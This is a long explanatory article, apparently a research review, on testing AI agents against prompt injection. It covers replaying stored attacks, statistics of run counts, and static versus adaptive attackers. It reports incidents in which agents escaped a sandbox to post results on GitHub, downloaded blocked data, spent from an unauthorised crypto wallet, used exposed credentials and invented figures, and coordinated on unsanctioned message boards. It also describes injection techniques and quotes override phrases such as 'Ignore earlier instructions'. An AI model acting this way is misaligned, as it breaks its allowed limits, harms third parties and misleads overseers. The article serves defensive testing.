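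Old attack text can still work when reused word for word. The published DTap attacks did slightly better than AHA's new ones, and the published AgentDyn attacks still succeeded in a few scenarios. However, these results don't test known wording in new channels, because Mao and colleagues replayed each text in the scenario it was written for.

To reuse a known attack prompt in a new place, a tester still has to find that place, write a user request that leads the agent to it, and check for the resulting harm. A prompt library doesn't cover these steps. A stock instruction might well have worked in the Slack channel's title, but only if the tester had thought to try titles.

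### Failures without an attacker

Some agent failures happen without any planted instructions, so testing new channels for prompt injection doesn't find them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the causes of incidents into system problems, context problems, and errors in the agent's reasoning. Prompt injection is an example of a context problem, but an agent can also fail by misreading a request, which is a reasoning error.

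OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed in a model built to work alone for long periods. In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark with instructions to post its results only to Slack. It instead followed the benchmark's rules, which told participants to submit results on GitHub. The model's sandbox, a restricted environment, should have blocked the upload. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a way out and then published the results.

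This case resembles an indirect injection, because text from outside overrode the user's instruction. But the text was an ordinary set of rules, not written as an attack, so an attack library probably wouldn't contain anything like it. A short test task might also have missed the failure, which depended on the model's persistence.

OpenAI began publishing such incidents under a formal reporting framework in September 2026. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six. By October 16, the list had grown to 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most had occurred in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

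The table adds four of these cases to the GitHub one. The last column is an inference about what a test would have to include to provoke the same failure.

| Task | What went wrong | What a test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Post benchmark results only to Slack | The agent published them on GitHub | Two sets of instructions that conflict |
| Research a question involving hospital data | The agent downloaded 24 years of data from a government website that had blocked its request | Information behind a barrier |
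| Complete a task that involved a payment | The agent paid from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it | Someone else's money within reach |
| Find earnings figures for a county | The agent used exposed credentials without permission, failed to find the figures and made them up | A question the agent can't answer |
| Use only local files | Agents uploaded files to public websites so that other agents could read them | Several agents working at once |

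These failures arose when an agent met an obstacle and had some means of getting around it. None of them began with an attacker's text, so no collection of injection prompts would provoke them.

Checking only the final answer could miss these failures too. In the hospital case, the automated grader did not consistently flag the agent's behaviour and marked some of the responses correct. Asking the model whether an action is allowed may not help much either. In the hospital and wallet cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical, but the model still took it.

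Some failures appear only when many agents run at once, and testing one agent at a time can't reveal how agents will use a shared channel. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in an experiment that was supposed to keep them isolated from one another. Redwood Research's investigation found that about 1,200 of them posted on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In another incident, agents used a German wiki as a message board. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI classed this as misalignment, meaning a failure to follow human intentions.

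OpenAI's list doesn't show how common these failures are, because reporting is voluntary and many of the incidents occurred while OpenAI was training or testing models, not in customer products. By June 2026, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had already collected 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and showed some deception. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

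Testers can reuse failures like these, but they have to store the situation instead of a prompt. OpenAI built new tests from the failures and found that models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in use. It also replayed a small set of the original environments with a new monitoring system, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. These replays are less exact than resending a stored prompt, because OpenAI couldn't perfectly reconstruct the environments and the model didn't always try the same thing again.

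## What is gained by re-running known attacks?

Developers change agents often by swapping the model, editing the system prompt, adding a tool or widening a permission. Any of these changes can let an old attack succeed again. Developers repeat a regression test after each change to check that it has not brought back a fixed fault or introduced a new one.

Stored attacks are useful for comparing versions of an agent because they are easy to repeat and stay the same. If only one thing changed between two runs, they also help the developer find the cause of a new failure. A failure is direct evidence of a fault, but a pass doesn't show that the agent would resist attacks outside the stored set.

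### How a change can reopen a hole

Suppose the agent in the Slack example currently ignores the planted instruction to send Alice a phishing link. The table lists four hypothetical changes that could make the agent follow the same instruction.

| What the developer changes | Why the old attack might succeed |
|---|---|
| Model | The new model follows instructions more faithfully, including planted ones |
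| System prompt | An edit removes a warning about instructions in web pages |
| Tool | The page reader starts passing hidden text to the model |
| Permission | The agent no longer asks the user before sending a message |

Some agents resist an attack only because they can't carry it out. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, report that models that are better at following instructions are in some cases easier to attack, and they warn against mistaking a lack of ability for security. An agent that resisted an attack for lack of ability may fail when the same attack is re-run after a model upgrade, even if its defences haven't changed.

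Changing an agent's tools can matter as much as changing its model. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) tested 13 models on summarising web pages that contained real injections, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text and 1.1% with a snapshot of the rendered page. The paper attributes this difference to plain text removing the clues that an instruction was hidden. A developer who switched an agent's page reader from snapshots to plain text might make the agent easier to hijack.

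With the raw server response, the models followed the injected instruction in only 0.2% of runs, but another 25.8% ended in an error because the page was too long for some models. A model that can read longer pages would avoid the error and might then follow the instruction.

A single setting can greatly change how often attacks succeed, but a setting that protects one agent may not protect another. Anthropic gives an example in its September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1, which also covers older models. An automated attacker made 2,800 attempts to hijack Claude Opus 5 while it operated a computer. It succeeded in 0.18% of them when the model reasoned in writing before acting, and in 3.57% when it didn't. In coding tasks, though, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded slightly less often without the reasoning (0.15% versus 0.3%).

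### When a safeguard weakens the agent

The same report describes a safety feature that probably made an agent easier to hijack. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly involving dangerous cybersecurity work, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Gray Swan trained Shade, an automated attacker, against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on newer ones. In 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts each, Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5. However, an older model answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Shade succeeded in 9.77% of those cases and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

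This comparison is confounded because the filter decided which model answered, and the attacks that triggered it may have been the stronger ones. Running the same attacks with the fallback switched off would be a better test. The difference also appeared only when the stored attacker program was reused. When Gray Swan replayed fixed texts from its public competition, the success rates were almost identical, at 0.06% with the older model and 0.07% without it.

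An upgrade can also improve one kind of resistance and weaken another. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every reported injection test. But it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, and it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. A developer who re-ran only the injection tests would have seen no decline.

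These cases all concern average success rates. None shows a specific attack that was fixed and then worked again after an update, which is the failure a regression test most directly checks for.

### What Google and Anthropic re-run

Google's Gemini team continuously runs a suite of attacks against past, current and future versions of the model. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) explains that searching for weaknesses by hand is too slow when models change so quickly. According to Shi and colleagues, the suite reuses the same methods but adapts their payloads to the target. Each method uses invented users and secrets to search for text that makes Gemini send out private information. An attempt succeeds only if Gemini calls the right function with the secret in the right format.

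The team behind Google's office products works from a catalogue of individual attacks. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, lists four sources: human red-teamers, automated attackers, outside researchers who claim rewards, and public disclosures. The team then takes each new attack through several steps:

1. It reproduces the attack and checks whether the catalogue already contains it.
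2. It records the technique and the kind of harm, and assigns the problem to an owner.
3. It generates variants of the attack and updates the defences.
4. It runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs, using a standard set of files, with the new defence on and then off.

Variants of known attacks matter because some of Google's quickest fixes only block a text pattern. An attacker can get around such a fix by changing a few words, and a test that replays the original text would still pass. Running the same attacks with and without a defence measures how much it contributes, since everything else stays the same.

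For the September 2026 version of the benchmark in Anthropic's model reports, Gray Swan removed duplicates and selected 1,804 competition attacks across 37 scenarios that had transferred well between models. The table gives Anthropic's reported chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the stated number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
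| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%, so fixed attacks still distinguish current models quite well. Old attacks can also remain dangerous for several model generations. In a separate browser test, Anthropic replayed attacks first generated against Claude Opus 4.7. With the additional safeguards off, 29 of 1,100 attempts worked on Fable 5.1, although the fallback to older models accounted for 21 of them.

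Comparisons between companies are harder because developers choose different tests. In a June 2026 comparison, VentureBeat lists Gray Swan's tools and an internal browser test for Anthropic. For OpenAI, it lists an internal test of connectors, which link a model to outside services.

### Do real attackers reuse text too?

Re-running known attacks is useful partly because real attackers on the open web mostly reuse old ones. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, collected in October 2025, for 3,963 phrases common in injections, then checked the matches by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387.

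The table shows what the injections were for. Some had more than one purpose.

| Purpose | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Output random numbers |
| Protect the site's content | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Replace the task for no clear reason | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
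| Improve someone's reputation | 1,521 | Write only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

Many of the people who wrote the injections were therefore site owners trying to keep automated readers away, and few wanted to steal from anyone. About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors, for example because they were in the headers that a server sends with a page.

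Khodayari and colleagues sorted the texts into 363 templates, of which 54 account for 95% of cases. The most common one, a demand for random numbers, appears 3,504 times across 373 hosts. Some of the repetition probably comes from one site putting the same text on hundreds of pages, rather than from people copying one another. Of the ten templates found on the most pages, eight appear on 15 hosts or fewer, and four on a single host.

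The wording was also simple. About 99% of the injections directly told the model to replace its task, and 43% added language typical of jailbreaks. The search method partly explains this, because the researchers looked for phrases such as orders to ignore previous instructions and would have missed injections in unfamiliar words or another language.

Many of the injections now online are also old. Of the pages that contained an injection in October 2025 and that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained one in the earlier copy. This figure doesn't measure how long a typical injection lasts, because it leaves out pages that no longer had one by October 2025.

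Most of these texts don't work. In the summarising experiment, models followed them in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models followed them in 4.2% of runs and closed models in 0.6%. The models only wrote summaries, so the experiment doesn't measure what an agent with tools would do.

Google reached similar conclusions in its own scan of the web, published in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and notices to keep AI agents out. The few attempts at theft were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced data-stealing prompts that researchers had published in 2025. Between November 2025 and February 2026, however, the number of malicious injections rose by 32%. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August, criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents. Such tools could make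 copying more common, since buyers of the same tool would probably send similar attacks.

A suite of plain override instructions realistically tests an agent against the attacks it will meet while browsing. It is a much weaker test against what a skilled attacker would send to a particular company, because that attacker has no reason to leave the attack text on a public page.

### How many times should each attack run?

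A single run is rarely enough to rule out an attack. If the runs are independent, an attack with success rate p fails in all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. An attack that works 5% of the time fails in all of ten runs with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the tester needs (1 − p)^n to be at most 0.05. Solving for n gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

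| True success rate | Chance that 10 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

The same formula shows what a tester can conclude when an attack fails every time. ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So if an attack fails in all n runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below roughly 3/n. This limit is about 5% after 59 failures and 1% after 300.

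This limit applies only to that attack, in that scenario, against that version of the agent. Pooling results from different attacks limits only their average success rate, which can hide a serious weakness. In Anthropic's browser test, for example, none of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 once the strongest safeguards were on. If the attempts are treated as independent, this result puts the average success rate below about 0.3%. But each of the 110 scenarios had only ten attempts, and ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% in that scenario.

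Only runs in which the agent reads the attack should count towards the sample size. If the agent opens the planted page in 30% of 59 runs, the tester has about 18 useful runs, and the chance of missing an attack that succeeds 5% of the time when read rises from 5% to 40%. Anthropic avoids this problem in its browser test by selecting environments in which the model always encounters the attack.

The formula also fails when a tester uses an average success rate to predict the effect of many attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Gray Swan's attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The reported rates are probably lower because some scenarios are easy to break and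 others very hard, so extra attempts on the hard ones achieve little.

### Telling a regression from chance

Comparing two versions takes more runs than detecting one success. If an update raises an attack's success rate from 5% to 10%, a tester would need about 430 runs on each version for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. In Anthropic's computer-use test, two successes against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5, each out of 2,800, were too few to show a difference between the models.

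Large suites also produce false alarms. Suppose 1,000 stored attacks each have a 1% chance of success against both the old and the new version. If the tester runs each attack once per version, about ten will succeed each time, and they will almost certainly be a different ten. The update would appear to have fixed ten vulnerabilities and introduced ten others, even though each attack's chance of success had stayed the same. If an attack's result changes, the tester should run it many more times on both versions before reporting a regression.

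Running every attack 59 times is often too expensive. For the 1,804 attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark, it would take more than 106,000 runs. Fable 5.1's result came from about 7,100 runs, or roughly four per attack if Gray Swan spread them evenly. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time has an 81% chance of failing in all four runs, so the benchmark measures the average success rate much better than the success rate of any single attack.

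One way to reduce the number of runs is to try every stored attack about five times after each change and keep the long series for attacks that have recently worked or could do serious damage. Five tries have a 97% chance of detecting an attack that has begun to succeed half the time, but they will usually miss one that has begun to succeed 5% of the time.

Some checks need only one run because they don't depend on the model's output. If the email tool should reject any address outside the company, the tester can check this by calling it directly with an outside address. Repeating this after every update takes almost no effort, and one check covers many stored attacks.

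### What to store with each attack

A useful regression test stores the whole scenario: the user's request, where the attack text appears, the starting files and accounts, the tools and permissions, and the exact model and settings. Without these details, a tester can't tell whether a different result comes from a change in the agent or a change in the test.

A changed default setting can alter what a test measures even if nobody edits the test. Gray Swan discovered that runs it had labelled "without thinking" in earlier Anthropic reports had used thinking, because the default had changed for newer models. Testers can prevent this by setting every option explicitly and recording the settings the model actually used.

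The scenario also needs to check what the agent did, not just what it wrote. Khodayari and colleagues found six runs in which a model warned about the injection and then obeyed it. A checker that searched the reply for a warning would have recorded these as successful defences. Anthropic's browser test uses a program inside each environment to check whether the injection worked.

### Near-duplicates and private cases

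Near-duplicates can distort a suite's score. For example, if a suite holds 90 versions of one template and ten unrelated attacks, an old agent might fall for only the 90 versions and a new agent for only the ten others. The attack success rate would drop from 90% to 10%, even though the new agent is vulnerable to more distinct attacks.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, of 100 | 90 | 10 |
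| Groups with a success, of 11 | 1 | 10 |

The update looks like a great improvement when testers count individual attacks, even though it blocked one group of attacks and made the agent vulnerable to ten others. Testers should report results both by attack and by group, and keep several versions from each group, since a repair may block only some of them.

Khodayari and colleagues removed differences in punctuation and capital letters, replaced numbers with a placeholder, and grouped texts whose remaining important words overlapped by more than 75%. This catches copies with small edits but misses the same trick when it is reworded. Damianakis and Psounis grouped by strategy instead, but their groups' agreement with the taxonomy was about halfway between chance and a perfect match, so a person still has to check them.

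Some test cases should stay private, because a model may have seen published attacks during training. Anthropic keeps the 110 environments in its browser test out of training for this reason. A developer who generates attack variants for training should likewise keep whole groups of related variants out of the training data. Otherwise, the test may contain a lightly edited copy of an attack the model has already learned to resist.

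Attacks collected against one model can also make that model look unusually weak, because people tailored the attacks to it. Anthropic therefore reports Gray Swan's results only for models that were not targets in the competitions that supplied the attacks.

### When to retire an attack

An attack that has the same result against every version doesn't help a tester compare them. Gray Swan has trained a stronger version of Shade for coding tasks, and Anthropic will use it as its main coding test from now on. The table compares the two attackers on the same 40 scenarios, with thinking on and without the extra safeguards.

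| Model | Older Shade, successful attempts | Newer Shade, successful attempts | Newer Shade, scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |

The newer attacker breaks nearly every scenario, so the last column hardly distinguishes the models, although the success rate per attempt still does. The ranking also changed, with Opus 5 doing better than both Fable models against the older Shade but worse than both against the newer one.

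Replacing the attacks also makes new results harder to compare with earlier ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of Gray Swan's benchmark. The September figure is 4.8%, but by then Gray Swan had added attacks and scenarios, and Anthropic had begun to include fallbacks to older models, so the rise doesn't show that Opus 5 became weaker.

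A developer can keep results comparable when changing test suites by running both the old and the new suite on at least one version of the agent before switching. Retired attacks are still worth a few runs after a major change, since a vulnerability that has stayed fixed for a year can return with the next model.

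## What does resistance to known attacks prove?

An agent that resists every attack in a library may still be vulnerable to a real attacker, who needs only one technique that works and can revise those that fail. Several research teams have tested agents with stock attacks and then with newer or adaptive ones, and the later attacks usually succeeded more often, sometimes much more often.

### The weakest technique sets the limit

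Damianakis and Psounis express the problem as an inequality. Let C be all the classes of injection technique and S the classes that a suite tests. For each class c, let R_c be the share of scenarios in which the agent survives the best possible attacker restricted to that class. Then:

min R_c over the classes in S ≥ min R_c over the classes in C

Every class in S is also in C, so the worst result in the suite can't be lower than the worst result overall. The suite gives the right answer only if it includes the weakest class. In this invented example, it does not:

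| Class | Scenarios survived | In the suite? |
|---|---|---|
| Structural spoofing | 90% | Yes |
| Social engineering | 85% | Yes |
| Obfuscation | 70% | No |
| Scenario framing | 40% | No |

The suite's worst result is 85% and the true worst result is 40%.

Even 40% is too optimistic, because a real attacker can switch between attack classes. Suppose scenario framing breaks the agent in six of ten scenarios, and obfuscation breaks it in three, including two where framing failed. An attacker who tries both breaks the agent in eight scenarios, so it survives only 20%.

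A static suite adds a further error because it tries only a few fixed texts from each class, and these are rarely the best attacks the class allows. Many developers also report an average across attacks, which hides the class that succeeds most often. Apart from chance variation, all these errors make the agent look safer than it is.

Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a set of tool-use scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker 60% of the time at 150 attempts. In the same scenarios, it survived only 36% of the time when the attacker was limited to turn injection, a form of structural spoofing that fakes a new turn in the conversation.

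An adaptive test can miss a weakness even when the attacker is free to exploit it. A general attacker can presumably use turn injection too, so a thorough one should have broken at least the 64% of scenarios broken by the attacker restricted to it, but the general attacker broke 40%. It may have spread its attempts over too many techniques to make any one of them work.

### What happened when testers wrote new attacks

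*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, gives an early comparison of stock and new attacks. The institute used the AgentDojo benchmark to test an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The strongest stock attack succeeded 11% of the time. A red team then developed new attacks on some of the benchmark's tasks and tried them on held-out tasks, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

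The red team didn't revise that attack during the final test, so it was as static as the stock attack. But people had written it recently, with this model in mind. Some of the gap between "static" and "adaptive" results may therefore come from the age of the static attacks.

In the broadest comparison, *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. According to Damianakis and Psounis, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. They succeeded at least 95% of the time against each of Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after untrusted text), Meta SecAlign and MELON.

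Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with the model's weights, a lot of computing power and full knowledge of the defence, and people often helped to create the attacks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) call this a valuable worst-case test but say it is hard to repeat or run at scale. They built an attacker that needs fewer resources and much less information.

AutoDojo starts with existing injections and ranks them by how often they work. In each round, a language model uses the ranking to generate hypotheses about why some injections worked better than others and what kind of defence is present. It writes one new injection, which AutoDojo tries on the agent and adds to the ranking. After a few rounds, AutoDojo returns the best of the new injections.

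Ma and colleagues tested ten defences across five models and six task suites. On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, five of the defences kept the stock attack's success rate at or near zero. AutoDojo found attacks that worked against four of those five. The clearest case was PIGuard, an injection-detection classifier, where the attack success rate rose from 0% to 28.0%. PIGuard still stopped most of the attacks, so it may be worth using, but its perfect score on the stock attack was badly misleading.

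Adapting an attack does not always help. In Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.0, adaptive attacks raised the success rate in 16 of 24 cases, according to SecurityWeek. In principle, an adaptive attacker can't do worse than a static one, because it can always resend the original text. If adapting brings no gain, either the original text was already about as effective as any alternative, or the search was too weak to find a better one.

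### When the two tests use different cases

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on seven existing defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the most successful static attack against each defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful of six adaptive attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

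The static figure comes from 420 attacked cases, but the adaptive figure comes from only 40. Running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have taken too many resources, so the researchers used what they call a "vulnerable subset", chosen separately for each model. If these cases were easier to break than the rest, even the static attacks would have succeeded more often on them.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 80 of the 420 cases are easy, and a stock attack breaks 60% of them but only 10% of the other 340. Its overall success rate is 82 out of 420, or about 20%. If a tester then runs the same attack on 40 of the easy cases, the success rate rises to about 60%, even though the attack hasn't adapted.

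The 20-point gap on Qwen3-4B therefore can't be attributed to adaptation alone. Running the stock attacks on the same 40 cases would isolate the effect of adaptation. The small sample also makes the individual figures imprecise. Among the defences that did best on the static benchmark, the highest success rate for adaptive attacks was 50.0% (20 of 40 cases), with a 95% margin of error of about 15 points either way.

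### Two agents with similar scores

Damianakis and Psounis avoid this problem because their attacker tries AgentDojo's stock template first and then reworks it in the same scenarios. They also tested a second model, Claude Haiku 5.5. The table compares it with Qwen3.6-35B and adds the results for Climbing the Hill, the attacker trained against increasingly robust targets.

| Attack | Qwen3.6-35B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
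|---|---|---|
| Stock template, one attempt | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| Stock template reworked, up to 601 attempts | 68.2% | 6.2% |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% (41 attempts) | 5.2% (100 attempts) |

Both models look fairly safe when tested with the stock template, since each resists it in about nine out of ten scenarios or more. The adaptive attackers broke most of the scenarios on Qwen but hardly any more on Haiku than the template had. A low success rate for the template therefore doesn't show whether a model will also resist adaptive attacks.

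The Haiku figures are less precise because they come from 97 scenarios, compared with 949 for Qwen. Haiku's three percentages represent four, six and five broken scenarios. But the difference between 68% and 6% is too large for sampling error to explain.

The same figures show that one resisted attack proves little. Suppose a tester knows that an agent runs on either Haiku or Qwen and thinks them equally likely. The stock template fails 95.9% of the time against Haiku and 89.6% against Qwen. One failed attempt raises the chance that the agent runs on Haiku from 50% to only 52%, and ten independent failures raise it to about 66%.

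### Three causes of a misleading pass

An agent that is easy to attack can still pass a static test if the test covers too few techniques, if the developers trained the agent on the published attacks, or if the attack templates are outdated. Each cause needs a different fix.

Most agent benchmarks use a narrow mix of techniques, which can make a defence look better than it is. Damianakis and Psounis report that in *ASPIRE*'s tests of three defences, MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities, PIGuard 12.5% and Spotlighting 7.3%. Yet PIGuard lowered the attack success rate the most. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

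Training on published attacks causes a different problem, because the test then partly measures memory. Suppose 80 of a suite's 100 attacks were in an agent's training data. The agent resists all 80 but falls for half of the other 20. The attack success rate is then 10% overall but 50% on unfamiliar attacks. A developer can cause this accidentally, since a public benchmark's text may end up in the web data used to train a model.

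Filters have the same problem. He et al. point out that a classifier learns from a fixed set of injection templates and may not recognise an attack written in another style. In one example, they turned an order to forward a report into a noun phrase containing no command and placed it in a sentence about what a meeting had agreed. For models trained to resist injections, they rewrote the order as a past-tense account of work already under way. Both versions kept the attacker's goal but removed the features the defence had learned to detect.

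A template can also stop working even if no one has trained a model on it. For example, an old template might fake the markers that separated the user's words from the model's in a 2023 chatbot. A newer model that uses different markers would ignore these, but might still follow instructions placed inside fake copies of its own markers. The tester would record that the model resists structural spoofing, even though the attack imitated the markers of a different system.

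Damianakis and Psounis argue that as models improve, a static benchmark increasingly measures how stale its templates are. Their results fit this claim. AgentDojo's stock template has a published success rate of 30.7% against GPT-4o-mini and reached 10.4% against Qwen3.6-35B. The test setups differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a developer who looked only at these two numbers would see a threefold improvement, even though adaptive attackers can break Qwen3.6-35B in most scenarios.

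The right follow-up test depends on the suspected cause:

| Suspected cause | Follow-up test | Result that would support the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technique mix | Attack with techniques that the suite leaves out | The new techniques succeed |
| Training on published attacks | Use the same techniques in new wording, on this model and on one trained without the attacks | New wording helps much more on the first model |
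| Stale templates | Update the names, formats and markers that the template imitates | The updated template succeeds |

The second test is often impractical because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. New wording that works on every model is weaker evidence, since the old wording may just have been poor.

### Low scores from agents that do less

An agent can also resist attacks in a way that stops it from doing its job. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in models trained to resist injections. In one task, the user asked an agent to change a password without further help. The ordinary model looked up a verification code with its tools and completed the change. The defended model asked the user for the code. It had apparently learned not to act on any guidance in a tool's output, including guidance it needed.

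An agent that stops early or calls fewer tools gives an attacker fewer opportunities, so the attack success rate may fall even if the agent has become no better at telling a planted instruction from a legitimate one. Dhouib and colleagues therefore report how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack.

An attack may also fail because the agent can't do what the attacker wants. To check for this, Damianakis and Psounis gave Qwen3.6-35B each attacker's goal directly, as if the user had asked for it, and ran it 50 times. If the agent never completes the task even then, the scenario provides little evidence about resistance. Most studies don't report how often the agent succeeds when asked directly, so readers tend to assume that an attacker could have reached a 100% success rate.

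### Do adaptive tests give attackers too much help?

Adaptive tests can exaggerate the danger from real attackers. The attacker in *AutoPI* knows the user's request and gets hundreds of attempts. After each one, it learns whether the attack worked and sees the agent's tool calls, their results and the agent's visible replies. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that this setup favors the attacker. Real attackers rarely know so much about their target, and each failed attempt could get them caught. They therefore say that their figures don't estimate the risk in everyday use.

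Ma and colleagues argue that AutoDojo's attacker is more realistic. It doesn't know what the user will ask or which defence is running, only what kinds of defence exist. It also has to write one text to target several possible users. For example, agents working for three people, each with their own request, might read the same hotel review. AutoDojo scores an injection by how many of these requests it hijacks, so one that hijacks two of the three scores 2.

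An outsider could plausibly obtain such a score. Someone who tricks agents into sending money can count the payments that arrive, even without seeing the failed attempts. According to Ma and colleagues, this attacker needs only to rent a language model and post content that agents might read.

The feedback would often be slow, though. After posting a review, the attacker would have to wait for enough agents to read it before trying the next version, and someone might delete or report it. If the target is a commercial agent, the attacker can avoid these problems by subscribing to it, planting text in their own account and trying hundreds of versions without alerting a victim. This works less well against a company's internal agent, because an outsider can't easily copy its tools and permissions.

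Adaptive attackers do better only partly because they make more attempts. On the first attempt against Qwen3.6-35B, Climbing the Hill broke 42.6% of AgentDojo's scenarios and PIMiner broke 31.9%, compared with 10.4% for the stock template. PIMiner had an unusual advantage because it had built its strategy library on the same benchmark and model. Climbing the Hill had trained on a related benchmark against other models, so its result is better evidence of what an attacker can do in one try after practising elsewhere.

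These objections are strongest when a developer is concerned about people who copy old injections onto public web pages, and weakest when the concern is an attacker who can practise on the same product and stands to gain a lot from one success.

Another response is to make a narrower claim, as Dhouib and colleagues do by limiting their threat model to static attacks, meaning attacks chosen without reference to the defended model. Against such attacks on AgentDojo, their training method, RAISED, lowered the attack success rate for Google's Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. The agent's completion rate for user tasks rose from 64.0% to 80.5% under attack and fell by only one percentage point when there was no attack.

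RAISED also makes the model less likely to pass by memorising templates, because the model writes its own training injections, without seeing the user's request, instead of copying them from a benchmark. The 1.0% is therefore better evidence of resistance than the same score from a model trained on AgentDojo's templates. But the test attacks are fixed and cover a limited range of techniques, so the result doesn't show how well the model would resist an adaptive attacker.

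### When an adaptive search also fails

A failed adaptive search is stronger evidence of resistance than a failed template, but it still shows only that one attacker failed with one budget. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences for image-recognition systems. Ma and colleagues note that all thirteen had already passed adaptive tests, but the attackers in those tests had not adapted well enough. Similarly, an older version of Gray Swan's Shade rarely succeeded against Claude Opus 5, while a newer version usually did.

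The results for Haiku 5.5 may therefore understate its vulnerability. Damianakis and Psounis used Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized model, to write their attacks, and a stronger model might have done better. Their two search strategies each broke six of the 97 scenarios but together broke seven, so each missed one that the other found.

The failure is still informative, because the same strategies had broken 43% and 68% of scenarios on Qwen. An attacker that has never succeeded anywhere may simply not work, so its failure is almost no evidence about the target. When an attacker has broken other agents in similar scenarios, its failure is good evidence that the new agent is harder to break, though not of how hard, since no one knows what a better attacker would achieve.

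A useful report of resistance describes the attacker as well as the agent. It includes the techniques the attacker tried, how many attempts it had, what it knew, and how well it did against a target with known weaknesses. "No successes in 600 attempts by an attacker that breaks two thirds of scenarios on a comparable agent" is much more informative than "0% attack success rate".

### Resistance that doesn't depend on wording

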